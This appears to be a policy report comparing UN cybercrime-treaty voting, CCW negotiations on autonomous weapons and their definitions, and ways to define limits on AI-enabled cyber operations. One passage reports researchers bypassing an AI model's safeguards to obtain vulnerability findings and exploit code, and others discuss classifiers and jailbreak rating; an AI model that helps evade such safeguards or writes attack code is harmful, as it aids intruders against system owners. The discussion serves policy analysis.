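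Russia, India and Egypt were among 23 states that voted to remove a clause saying that nothing in the treaty permits governments to suppress human rights. Another 102 states voted to keep it, and 26, including China, abstained. A proposal to delete the article on safeguards for investigative powers got 11 votes. Four other votes concerned the wording of the offences involving child sexual abuse material and intimate images, where the objecting states feared that exceptions would create loopholes. One of these, on a proposal by Iran, came closest to passing, with 51 votes in favour and 94 against.

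The committee then approved the whole treaty without a vote. Iran, which had lost on every point, did not prevent this, and neither did Russia, which distanced itself only from the title. In the CCW, any of the 23 states could have held up the treaty until the human rights clause was removed, and any supporter of the clause could have refused a treaty without it, so there might well have been no treaty. The two-thirds threshold made no difference to these seven proposals, which would also have failed under the simple majority that Russia originally wanted.

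The possibility of a vote probably affected the bargaining well before anyone called for one. Outnumbered governments could not rely on refusing to agree, so they had to look for allies or compromises. According to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, Mexico wanted the treaty to take effect after 60 ratifications and Russia after 30, and the committee settled on 40. Russia also failed to get its long list of additional crimes into the text. The title of an account by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, contrasts Moscow's request with the treaty on hacking and fraud it received. In return, the committee would later discuss a supplementary protocol that could add further offences.

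### Signatures, ratifications and objections

The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime by consensus in December 2024, five years after approving the Russian proposal. In October 2025, 72 countries signed it in Hanoi. By 4 December 2026, 96 had signed, including Australia, Canada, Britain and two-thirds of the EU's members (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The United States has not signed.

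Signing does not make a country a party, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam have ratified the convention. It needs 37 more ratifications to take effect. All three countries have also opted out of the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice, according to the reservations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

The sharpest criticism has come from human rights groups and technology companies. The Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* sets out their fears that governments will use the treaty to widen surveillance, restrict speech and pursue critics abroad. Parties must be able to collect internet traffic in real time to help foreign investigators. Meduza notes that they need only be able to do this for individual requests and are not obliged to intercept everyone's traffic. The treaty also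 allows a government to refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Whether these protections work will depend on the governments applying them, and there is no practice to judge yet because the treaty is not in force.

Security researchers have a more specific worry about prosecution, because they often find flaws by probing systems, sometimes without the owner's permission. Article 7 lets a country limit the crime of illegal access to people who break through security measures in order to obtain data or with some other dishonest intent, as Azerbaijan has done. A country without this limit could prosecute a researcher who entered a system, copied nothing and reported the flaw. Companies and civil society groups had asked for clear intent requirements during the negotiations. The risk of prosecution could discourage people from reporting vulnerabilities,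 which governments should encourage under the 2015 norms.

China wants the protocol to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, and Russia's draft includes criminal uses of AI alongside extremism and public disorder, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026) in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*. They argue that the convention's existing text is technologically neutral, so using AI to commit an offence does not by itself create a new kind of crime. The convention already covers a criminal who uses an AI agent to break into a company, if the ordinary elements of the offence are present. The EU and Britain have asked for evidence of a gap before governments add anything. The convention also needs 60 parties before they can consider adopting a protocol.

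A committee that can vote may still fail to decide. In January 2026 the committee met in Vienna to write the rules for the future conference of the treaty's parties. Russia, the African Group and others wanted tight restrictions on observers from civil society and business, while the EU, Japan and some Latin American states wanted open participation. The meeting ended without agreement, and Tennant, also of the Global Initiative, reports that the formal talks would not resume until January 2027. The General Assembly had told the committee to work under its earlier resolutions, which contain the two-thirds rule, but nobody forced a vote. The dispute resembles the one over observers in the CCW, despite the different decision rule.

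### How far the comparison goes

| Process | Decision rule | Years | Legal force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber expert groups | Consensus among selected states | 2004 to 2021 | Non-binding | State behaviour |
| Cyber working groups | Consensus, open to all UN members | Set up in 2018, ended in 2025 | Non-binding | State behaviour |
| Global Mechanism | Consensus, open to all UN members | Since 2026 | No binding rules so far | State behaviour |
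| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Consensus, then two-thirds vote | 2019 to 2024 | Binding on parties once 40 ratify | Crimes by individuals, sharing of evidence |
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | Consensus | Since 2013 | No binding rules so far | State weapons |

Russia, China and the United States have repeatedly agreed on cyber norms by consensus, but consensus has not produced a binding rule on what states do to each other in cyberspace. The CCW's record on autonomous weapons looks much the same in this respect, since its eleven guiding principles have not become law either.

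The one process that allowed a vote if consensus failed produced a treaty, but on an easier subject. Its chair stressed that the aim was to prohibit certain behaviour by individuals, not to regulate states. Governments could support it without giving up their own cyber operations. Russia, which did most to weaken the CCW mandate, had proposed the treaty. The decision rule, the subject and the interests of a major power all differed from those in Geneva, so the treaty's success cannot show how much the rule alone mattered. The seven votes do show that the option to vote can protect a particular clause from a determined minority.

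The UN has never tried to set binding limits on governments' own hacking by a two-thirds vote, so it is unclear whether such a vote could produce them. A majority could probably adopt a text, but the states with the most to give up could decline to join, as the United States has so far declined to sign the cybercrime convention.

A voluntary norm on AI-enabled operations would be closer to what the consensus bodies have agreed before, but it would still depart from recent practice. Although the 2015 report left open the possibility of additional norms, later groups have explained and reaffirmed the existing eleven without agreeing on a new one.

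## The dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon

Delegates in Geneva spent much of the thirteen years before the November 2026 conference debating which weapons the talks should cover. The definition determines who has to give something up. Many warships carry guns that detect, track and fire on incoming missiles on their own, because a sailor would react too slowly. A ban on every weapon that picks its own targets would cover these guns, and navies would refuse it. A definition narrow enough to exclude them may also exclude the drones that campaigners most want to stop.

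Arguments about definitions are therefore partly arguments about obligations. A government can accept a wide definition if it expects only mild rules, but it wants a narrow one if it expects a ban.

### Four formulas

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the weapons expert group's draft of December 2025, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Identifying means recognising that an object is, say, a tank. Selecting means settling on that tank as the one to attack, and engaging means striking it. If a drone marks vehicles on a screen and a pilot decides which to hit, the drone has only identified them.

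The US Department of Defense has used a similar definition since 2012. Conn (2016) quotes it as a system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", including systems that a person supervises and could override. The same directive separately requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so it can mean approving each shot or deciding once, before launch, where and when to send the weapon.

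China offered the narrowest definition, in an April 2018 working paper that listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, it operates without human intervention or control for the whole task, it cannot be stopped once started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns by itself, expanding its abilities beyond what people expected. Most readers think a weapon must have all five to meet the definition. Hardly any real system does, and it is difficult to see why an army would want one that did. A ban based on this definition would not constrain any country, including China. In 2022 China used the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" systems, and classed highly autonomous weapons that stay under human control as "acceptable".

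Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross also used it in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference. The phrase describes how people use a weapon, so the same weapon could meet the standard on one mission and fail it on another. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) counts users' practical understanding of a system as a key part of such control. There is no agreement on how much control is enough to be meaningful.

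The December draft used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The words "judgement" and "appropriate" come from the Americans and "control" from the campaigners. Each side can read the phrase in its own way.

### Banning some systems and restricting the rest

Many governments now favour a two-tier approach, in which a treaty could define autonomous weapons widely, ban a few of them outright and put conditions on the others. This makes a definition easier to agree on, because a weapon it covers would not necessarily be banned. Navies, for example, could accept a definition that covers their missile-defence guns and still keep them.

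Under the December draft, the ban covered systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause needless suffering, or whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. For all other systems, states were to limit the types of target, and the duration, area and number of attacks a system could carry out by itself. They were also to ensure that a system could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that someone could switch it off in time or it would disable itself.

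Even the United States accepted this structure, at least for a non-binding text. On 3 September 2026 its delegate spoke of the need to identify prohibitions and develop a regulatory framework, according to the UN transcript. A few days later, Russia told the committee preparing the Review Conference that it saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions or prohibitions.

The draft was weak in its upper tier, which added little to existing law. International humanitarian law already forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons, whatever technology they use. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two additions so that the text would do more than restate the law (ICRC, *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The first would have banned autonomous weapons that target people. The second would have limited other autonomous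 weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning and protected by the afternoon, and an autonomous weapon may not detect the change.

### One weapon under each formula

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The usual radar-hunting example is Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s. The crew launches it towards an area where they expect air defences. It detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives at the source of any match. No person confirms the target after launch. Harpy is built to destroy equipment, but people are often nearby.

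| Formula | Does it cover the munition? | What the army would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group, September 2026 | Probably: it finds, chooses and strikes a radar, and can kill the crew | It could keep the weapon, within restrictions |
| US directive | Yes: nobody intervenes after launch | Perhaps little: a commander's choice of area and time before launch could count as "appropriate" human judgment |
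| China, 2018 | No: it attacks only radars and does not learn | Nothing |
| Meaningful human control | Depends on the mission | Long searches over places where civilians live |

The expert group's answer is only "probably" because of two disputes in its final week, one of them about lethality. The December draft made clear that a system could still count if someone used it only to damage objects. According to the United Nations' transcript of the 31 August meeting, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea wanted to add lethal force to the main definition, and Panama objected that humanitarian law also protects people from injury and civilian property from damage. The agreed definition added "loss of life", so a manufacturer could now argue that a munition aimed at an antenna is not lethal. That argument is weak because the definition covers what a system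 is "capable" of doing, and the warhead can kill.

The other dispute was over where to put the word "specific". The draft definition covered systems for which a human sets target parameters, such as "any radar of this type", but excluded those that attack only a target, or a group of targets, that a human has determined. The chair suggested "specific group of targets", while Bangladesh, the Red Cross and others preferred "group of specific targets". Under the chair's wording, an officer who sent a munition after "the radars of that brigade" could say that a human had chosen the group, so the weapon was not autonomous. Under the alternative, the exclusion would apply only if someone had picked out each radar, so a munition that attacks whichever one switches on would remain covered.

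Ireland considered the exclusion a loophole if its wording ignored time and distance. An operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies, because radars and the people around them move. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. A condition like this matters for the radar-hunting weapon, which might strike minutes or hours after launch.

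### The last night of the September session

The expert group's elements became weaker in stages. On the morning of 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised text that left out an earlier paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like treaty language. The chair thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already have, so he removed the paragraph. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this but did not block the text.

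Most delegations that spoke that day said they could live with what remained. On 4 September, Le Poidevin of Reuters described late changes and deletions from the United States and Russia, and quoted a senior diplomat who said the American position had hardened over six months.

The fullest account of what happened next is a Washington Post investigation of 26 September, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to the Post, as summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and civil society observers had left. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly double the number in many others. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, the duty to take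 ethical considerations into account, and a provision for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) quotes one of the Post's sources calling the process "a death of a thousand cuts". Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

Other evidence supports most of this. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also blames Russia and the United States, among others. It reports that the text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethics, no longer mentions design and development, and now covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. The following week, Austria openly complained of "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. The claim that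 human review of targets was deleted rests mainly on the Post's sources, although Panama did regret the absence of some practical measures for applying human judgement and control.

Human Rights Watch had protested the deletion of the wording on predictability in January, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The wording was back in the text by August, and the Red Cross called it essential. On 3 September the chair kept it, with clarifications for delegations that did not regard the terms as agreed language in humanitarian law.

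The objection has some merit. The American delegate, whose government belongs to fewer of the relevant treaties than many others, wanted the text to distinguish accurately between existing law and new policy, and "explainable" is not a term from the law of armed conflict. But a non-binding document could have presented these safeguards as good practice. The Pentagon's own 2023 directive requires technologies that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" (annotated in Scharre 2023). The United States apparently worried less about the safeguards than about other governments holding it to them. The directive's wording may change, because President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026, which had not appeared by late September.

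The expert group adopted its report in a session that ran into the early hours of 5 September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the surviving elements included the definition, the application of humanitarian law with related prohibitions and regulations, and a requirement of human control and judgement. Measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability also survived. Italy's delegate noted that human control may be direct or indirect. France listed missing elements, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

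Human Rights Watch considered the text significantly watered down but still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In August the Red Cross had also called the July draft a sufficient basis, but had urged states to keep the parts it considered essential, including the predictability and reliability requirements.

Even the agreed definition is open to argument. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the final one refers to components "operating together". The chair considered the meaning unchanged, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, disputes this. For example, the radar hunter might receive its search area from a drone that relies on a satellite and an analysis program on the ground. These parts work together, but the combination may change with every attack, so nobody can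 say in advance where the weapon system ends. Read literally, the definition might also require some states to carry out legal reviews of sensors that are not weapons.

### How the blinding laser ban avoided the problem

By 1995 armed forces were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and many of these could damage a person's eyes. The CCW's Protocol IV prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary corrective lenses, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. It expressly excludes blindness that occurs as a side effect of legitimate military use, including using lasers against optical equipment. It does not define a dangerous laser, but it does define permanent blindness, as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, with a threshold on the standard eye chart.

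A government could check its stocks against this wording and see which weapons it would lose. Because the wording is precise, it still lets an army use a laser designed for something else, even if the laser blinds people, provided that the army takes feasible precautions to avoid blinding them.

The closest equivalent to the laser ban is the Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording very close to the CCW's existing definition of an anti-personnel mine. The proposal is somewhat broader than the laser ban because it applies to how armies use a system as well as to its design. Still, it defines the banned weapons by what triggers them, so nobody would have to measure autonomy. It would cover a drone that searches for soldiers but not the radar hunter.

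The draft the group took into its final session contained no such ban, although the ban was one of the clearest proposals available. Lack of clarity therefore can't be the main reason for leaving it out. The ban would also have required armies to give up something they may want to use.

### Obstacle or pretext

One explanation for why the definition took so long is that the subject was difficult, and delegates could not regulate weapons they were unable to describe. The American delegate said in September that a definition had "long eluded us", partly because the technology was changing and partly because a text could easily cover too much or too little. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* also cites policymakers' difficulty in putting their concerns into concepts, as well as distrust between states and a debate that offered only a treaty or nothing.

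The other explanation is that some states kept the question open because it gave them a respectable reason to wait. Stars and Stripes' *Future of warfare could be a lot more grisly than Ukraine* (2022) combines the two, describing delegates baffled by the technology and military powers, such as Russia, that were happy to let time run out.

The events of autumn 2026 suggest that the missing definition was not the main obstacle to a negotiating mandate. Even after agreement on a definition in September, Russia and the United States still refused a mandate in November, and the reported bargaining over it hardly touched the definition. The agreement did help with governments that were already sympathetic. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and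 Human Rights Watch counted 76 a year later.

After the 42 countries made their statement, the campaign group Article 36 had judged it "possible (bordering on likely)", in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations even with a text ready.

The test is not perfect, because states risked little by agreeing in September. Portugal reminded delegates that they were not negotiating a treaty and so had more room for flexibility, and France made a similar point. A government might accept a loose definition in a non-binding report and reject the same words in a protocol. The expert group also asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so no state is committed to the definition if treaty talks ever begin.

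Russia's record fits the second explanation best. In 2017 it argued that understanding of these weapons was too approximate to justify preventive limits. In 2026 it joined the consensus on a definition and still saw no need for limits. The United States, by contrast, does not seem to have used the lack of a definition to delay the talks. It had a working definition before they began, helped write the group's version and praised the result, while opposing a binding treaty.

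Treaty supporters also argued over wording, and their attempts to close loopholes led to some of the longest exchanges in the final week. But they did not insist on settling the wording before negotiating a treaty. Ireland called it futile to seek a watertight definition first, and Bangladesh said it was not looking for perfection. The difficulty of defining these weapons probably delayed the talks by several years. By November 2026 it was no longer what prevented treaty negotiations, though Sari expects the unresolved points to return in any future negotiations, where a state that wants more time will have real questions to raise.

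## What an agreement on AI-enabled cyber operations would have to define

Delegates in Geneva argued at length over the word "specific", but they could all picture a radar-hunting munition. Negotiators on cyber operations would have no comparable physical object to refer to. An attacker's main tool may be a general-purpose AI model that other customers use to write business software. The model is useful to the attacker because it can find flaws in code, and defenders need the same skill to repair them.

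A dispute in June 2026 showed how hard it is to tell the two uses apart. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of this and on 12 June put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had obtained only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Anthropic had an interest in that reading, but it also reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June in return for security commitments (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*,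 2026). The company and the government had no common standard for deciding whether the model had done something dangerous.

This is the dual-use problem, which is much older than AI. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that early efforts to restrict biological weapons considered limits on breweries, because the same equipment can make both beer and weapons. The overlap is closer in cyber operations, because an attacker and a defender can give a model the same instruction, while a brewer would have to change what goes into the tanks to make a weapon.

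An agreement could still define its limits by the tool, the user's purpose, the target, the effect, or what an AI system can measurably do.

### The tool: the control on intrusion software

Governments have already tried to define hacking tools for an international agreement. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of military and dual-use goods and require export licences for them under their own laws. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. Britain and France negotiated a new control in response, and the group, which then had 41 member states, adopted it in 2013 (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

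The text defined "intrusion software" as software that was designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracted or altered data or changed the normal running of a program so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The members controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, apparently because researchers need to exchange samples of malicious code. The controls were aimed at commercial spying kits like those that the company Hacking Team sold to police and intelligence agencies.

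Security researchers objected that the definition described ordinary programming. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, pointed out that antivirus programs and remote management software also change how other programs run. Their examples included Detours, a Microsoft library that developers use to repair running software, and an early Windows firewall that installed itself in this way. They also argued that controlling the tools was no safer than controlling the malicious code, because researchers make progress by automating their work. They feared the rule would catch techniques such as automatic exploit generation, in which a program finds a flaw and writes the code to exploit it, as AI agents now routinely do.

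The United States proposed its version of the control in 2015. Companies would have needed licences to export commercial penetration-testing products, which imitate an attack to check a client's defences, and potentially to share any exploit with a foreign national. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal after many objections. In December 2016 American negotiators failed to get the other 40 members to agree to narrower wording. The members change their list only by consensus (US Federal Register, 2015), so the rule that blocks new limits elsewhere also kept this badly drafted one in place.

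The amendment came in December 2017. *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, an article in The Hill by Katie Moussouris, a technical expert in the talks, explains that under the old text, defenders in different countries might have needed licences to share the control software of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) while trying to shut it down. According to Moussouris, paperwork could have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. The new text exempted the sharing of technology for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", and software that only delivers updates the system's owner has authorised. It also covered tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software instead of any tool that operates or communicates with it. Hinck also dates this last change to 2017, but slides on the Wassenaar Arrangement's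 *Changes made to the lists* between 2012 and 2016 already contain the phrase "command and control".

The exemptions made the control workable by adding a test of purpose. A sender can export a technical file without a licence to report a flaw, but may need one to export the same file for another purpose. The American rules of 2022 go further. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, explains that the rules do not cover exploits themselves and allow many exports of hacking tools without a licence. But the main exception does not apply if the exporter "knows or has reason to know" that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. The exception is also stricter for government customers in certain countries than for private ones.

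A definition by tool lets officials check a product against a list. The Wassenaar wording would probably miss the most capable AI products, because it covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate or control intrusion software, and developers design frontier models for general use. Similar wording worked in the ban on blinding lasers because some lasers were designed to blind. The American rules also exclude publicly available software, so the same approach would leave out open-weight models. The June 2026 controls avoided these problems by naming two models, which was clear but did not cover other models that could do what had alarmed the government.

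### The purpose: filters that guess at intent

Negotiators could instead ban searching for flaws in order to attack and permit searching in order to repair them. This comes closest to what people object to. But anyone can claim a defensive purpose, and even a sincere purpose may change. An agency might collect flaws to protect its own government's networks and use one of them against another country two years later.

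AI companies face this problem with every request. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. A classifier cannot detect why someone is asking, so it sorts requests by how they look. Building a chain of exploits counts as harmful. Looking for vulnerabilities is ambiguous, and Fable 5 blocks it along with a wide margin of requests that are probably harmless. After the Amazon report, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends the list of restricted tasks to new ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

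A company can refuse more requests than necessary because it can pass blocked ones to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, and give vetted customers a version with fewer restrictions. A treaty has no equivalent of the weaker model, so banning everything that looked ambiguous would prohibit much of the work that keeps software safe. If the treaty banned only plainly hostile operations, governments would describe theirs as something else.

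### The target and the effect

An agreement could put certain systems off limits whatever the attacker's tools or motives, as the UN's 2015 norm on critical infrastructure partly does. It would not have to define AI, but it would leave every other system unprotected, and protected and unprotected systems can be hard to separate. A cloud provider may host a hospital's records and a defence ministry's email on the same machines. An AI agent may not recognise whose system it has reached, much as a munition may not detect that the soldiers have left the bus it is targeting.

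An agreement could instead forbid a particular harm, whichever system is affected. Bratus and colleagues took a similar approach in 2014, when they proposed that Wassenaar control software designed to send data out of a computer without the informed permission of its owner or user. They chose that step because spying on dissidents always involves it. Their definition still concerned the software's design, but it started from the harm and did not depend on the techniques used to cause it.

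Which effects an agreement prohibits determines which governments lose something. A ban on exfiltration, the secret removal of data, would have been a sensible limit on commercial spyware, but as a general limit on states it would outlaw espionage. A ban on disruption would still allow espionage, as well as intrusions that have not yet disrupted anything. Negotiators would also have to decide how serious a disruption must be, and whether unintended damage would violate the agreement.

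### The capability: thresholds for AI models

The remaining approach regulates AI systems according to what they can do. Companies have some experience with it. Anthropic published the first safety framework based on capability thresholds in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks influenced legislation in California, New York and the EU.

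AI companies' safety frameworks treat cyber differently. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. None concerns cyberattacks, although Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking abilities. The company handles that risk through safeguards and decisions about access. OpenAI's April 2025 framework does set cyber thresholds. A model reaches the "high" level if, for example, it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. The "critical" level requires it to do far more against well-defended systems without human help.

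The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names cyber offence as one of four risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess. It describes this risk as help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making them much easier for newcomers. Each provider sets its own measurable risk tiers. This wording can still apply as models change, but two companies could test the same system and disagree in good faith about whether it had crossed the threshold.

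Precise thresholds are possible for some technologies. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies* (2022) controls computers whose "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops. An exporter multiplies each processor's calculations per cycle by its clock speed and a fixed weighting factor, then adds the results. The figures come from the computer's specifications, so two governments should reach the same answer. No formula predicts from an AI model's size or design whether it can break into a network. Someone has to test it, and the result depends on the testers' skill, the tools they give the model, and whether its safeguards are on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might fall on different sides of a threshold even though they share the same underlying model.

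Fixed tests also become outdated quickly. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, a year after its first policy, because the most accurate ones kept changing. In cyber, Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion designed by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that it solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. A threshold set at 32 steps would have covered only one model in the spring of 2026. By 1 December two OpenAI models had also broken into the institute's much harder Zero Energy network. The UN cybercrime convention took five years to negotiate, so a test its drafters chose at the start would have been outdated by the end.

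Anthropic's proposal for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, avoids this by using a moving baseline. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. An agreement could define dangerous models the same way, and the threshold would never need updating. But it would rise whenever somebody released a stronger open-weight model. If each new model added only a little to what was already available, none would count as dangerous, even as attacks became steadily easier.

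Governments would also bargain over where to set the threshold. Lewis writes that China, in conventional arms talks, was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A cyber threshold set just below the best American models would have the same effect as long as Chinese models were weaker.

An agreement would do better to define the operations it covers by capability than by autonomy. The Geneva definition depends on whether a human intervenes after activation. WannaCry would arguably have met an equivalent test in 2017, since worms spread by themselves without any AI, and an attacker could escape the definition by having someone approve each step. The absence of a human decision is a large part of what people object to in autonomous weapons, but a hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack suffers the same harm whether or not a person approved the attack.

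### One flaw in a widely used router

Suppose an AI agent finds a flaw in a popular router's software that lets a stranger take over the router by sending it a carefully constructed message. The agent writes a short program to confirm this. Up to this point, the work is the same whether the agent is being used by the router's maker, an intelligence service or a criminal group. Even the maker wants the working program, to prove that the flaw is real and that the repair works.

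| Line drawn by | Router's maker | Intelligence service | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Covered only if the rule includes general-purpose agents | Same as the maker | Same as the maker |
| Purpose | Allowed | Depends on plans it keeps secret | Banned |
| Target | Allowed, since it tests its own router | Banned if it enters a listed network | Banned if it enters a listed network |
| Effect | Allowed, unless a test causes an outage | Allowed while it only copies data | Banned once it locks or destroys data |
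| Capability | Covered if the agent is above the threshold | Same as the maker | Same as the maker |

Under a definition by tool, the answer depends on the agent, not on who runs it. A rule with the Wassenaar wording would probably not apply to any of the three, unless somebody had specially adapted the agent to write exploits. Without exemptions, a broader rule would hurt the honest finder most, because criminals would not apply for a licence. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*, critics of the 2015 American proposal described researchers who discover a flaw in a foreign company's product and cannot tell the company at once.

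A definition by purpose easily separates the software's maker from the criminals, at least in principle. The intelligence service is harder to classify because it may not have decided whether to report the flaw, use it or keep it. Even a complete record of its work might therefore not show its purpose.

A rule on targets would apply only once someone uses a software flaw. Even then, the same router model may be used in homes, ministries and hospitals, and intruders often use hijacked routers as relays to hide their route to another target. Negotiators would have to decide whether passing through a hospital's router counts as attacking the hospital. A rule on effects would cover criminals who use the flaw to lock the hospital's files, but not an intelligence service that uses it to read a ministry's email.

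Under a capability threshold, the maker would need approved access to the agent, as the firms in Anthropic's consortium have for Mythos models. That access would give it a head start over the criminals if weaker models couldn't find the flaw. If an open-weight model could find it, the threshold would delay only the people who obeyed it. A limit based on autonomy would work even less well, because it might restrict a maker that left the agent running unattended all weekend but not a criminal who checked every step.

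Applying a definition by purpose requires knowing intent. A definition by tool can be applied from the product's design alone, but once it includes the exemptions defenders need, officials again have to ask why someone is sending a file. A definition by capability does not depend on intent, but testers need access to the model. Anyone can test an open-weight model, while a company or intelligence service would have to give outsiders access to its private models.

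Outsiders can judge only targets and effects, and usually only after the damage, when the victim can see which system failed and for how long. Identifying the intruder is a separate problem. A definition based on either targets or effects would still allow the intelligence service to find the router flaw, tell nobody and keep it for years.

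## What the major powers want in each field

National interests shape the talks on both autonomous weapons and cyber operations. For example, a government whose intelligence service keeps a router flaw secret would lose an advantage under stricter rules. But some governments take different positions in the two fields. Russia refused in November to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, yet it has asked for a binding convention on cyberspace since 2011. France and Germany want negotiations on autonomous weapons but rely on existing law and voluntary norms for cyberspace. The United States resists new treaties in both fields.

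### Who opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons

American opposition has hardened over the past three years. In 2023 the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked for a report. It also promoted its own political declaration on military AI, which dozens of governments endorsed. In October 2026 it voted against a resolution calling for negotiations. Earlier that year neither the United States nor China signed a voluntary declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, and Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that their refusal made other countries more hesitant. Since the United States declined even a voluntary declaration, its objections go beyond whether an agreement is legally binding.

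American policy at home may be moving the same way. In June, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy within 90 days, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The new version may drop the safeguards that American diplomats helped remove from the Geneva text. If it keeps them, the United States will still hold its own forces to standards that it does not want in an international document.

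The Pentagon plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. A voluntary text would let American forces change their methods as they gain experience with these weapons, and the president would not need the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty requires.

Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the Russian delegation also pointed to a 2024 Russian paper that called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.

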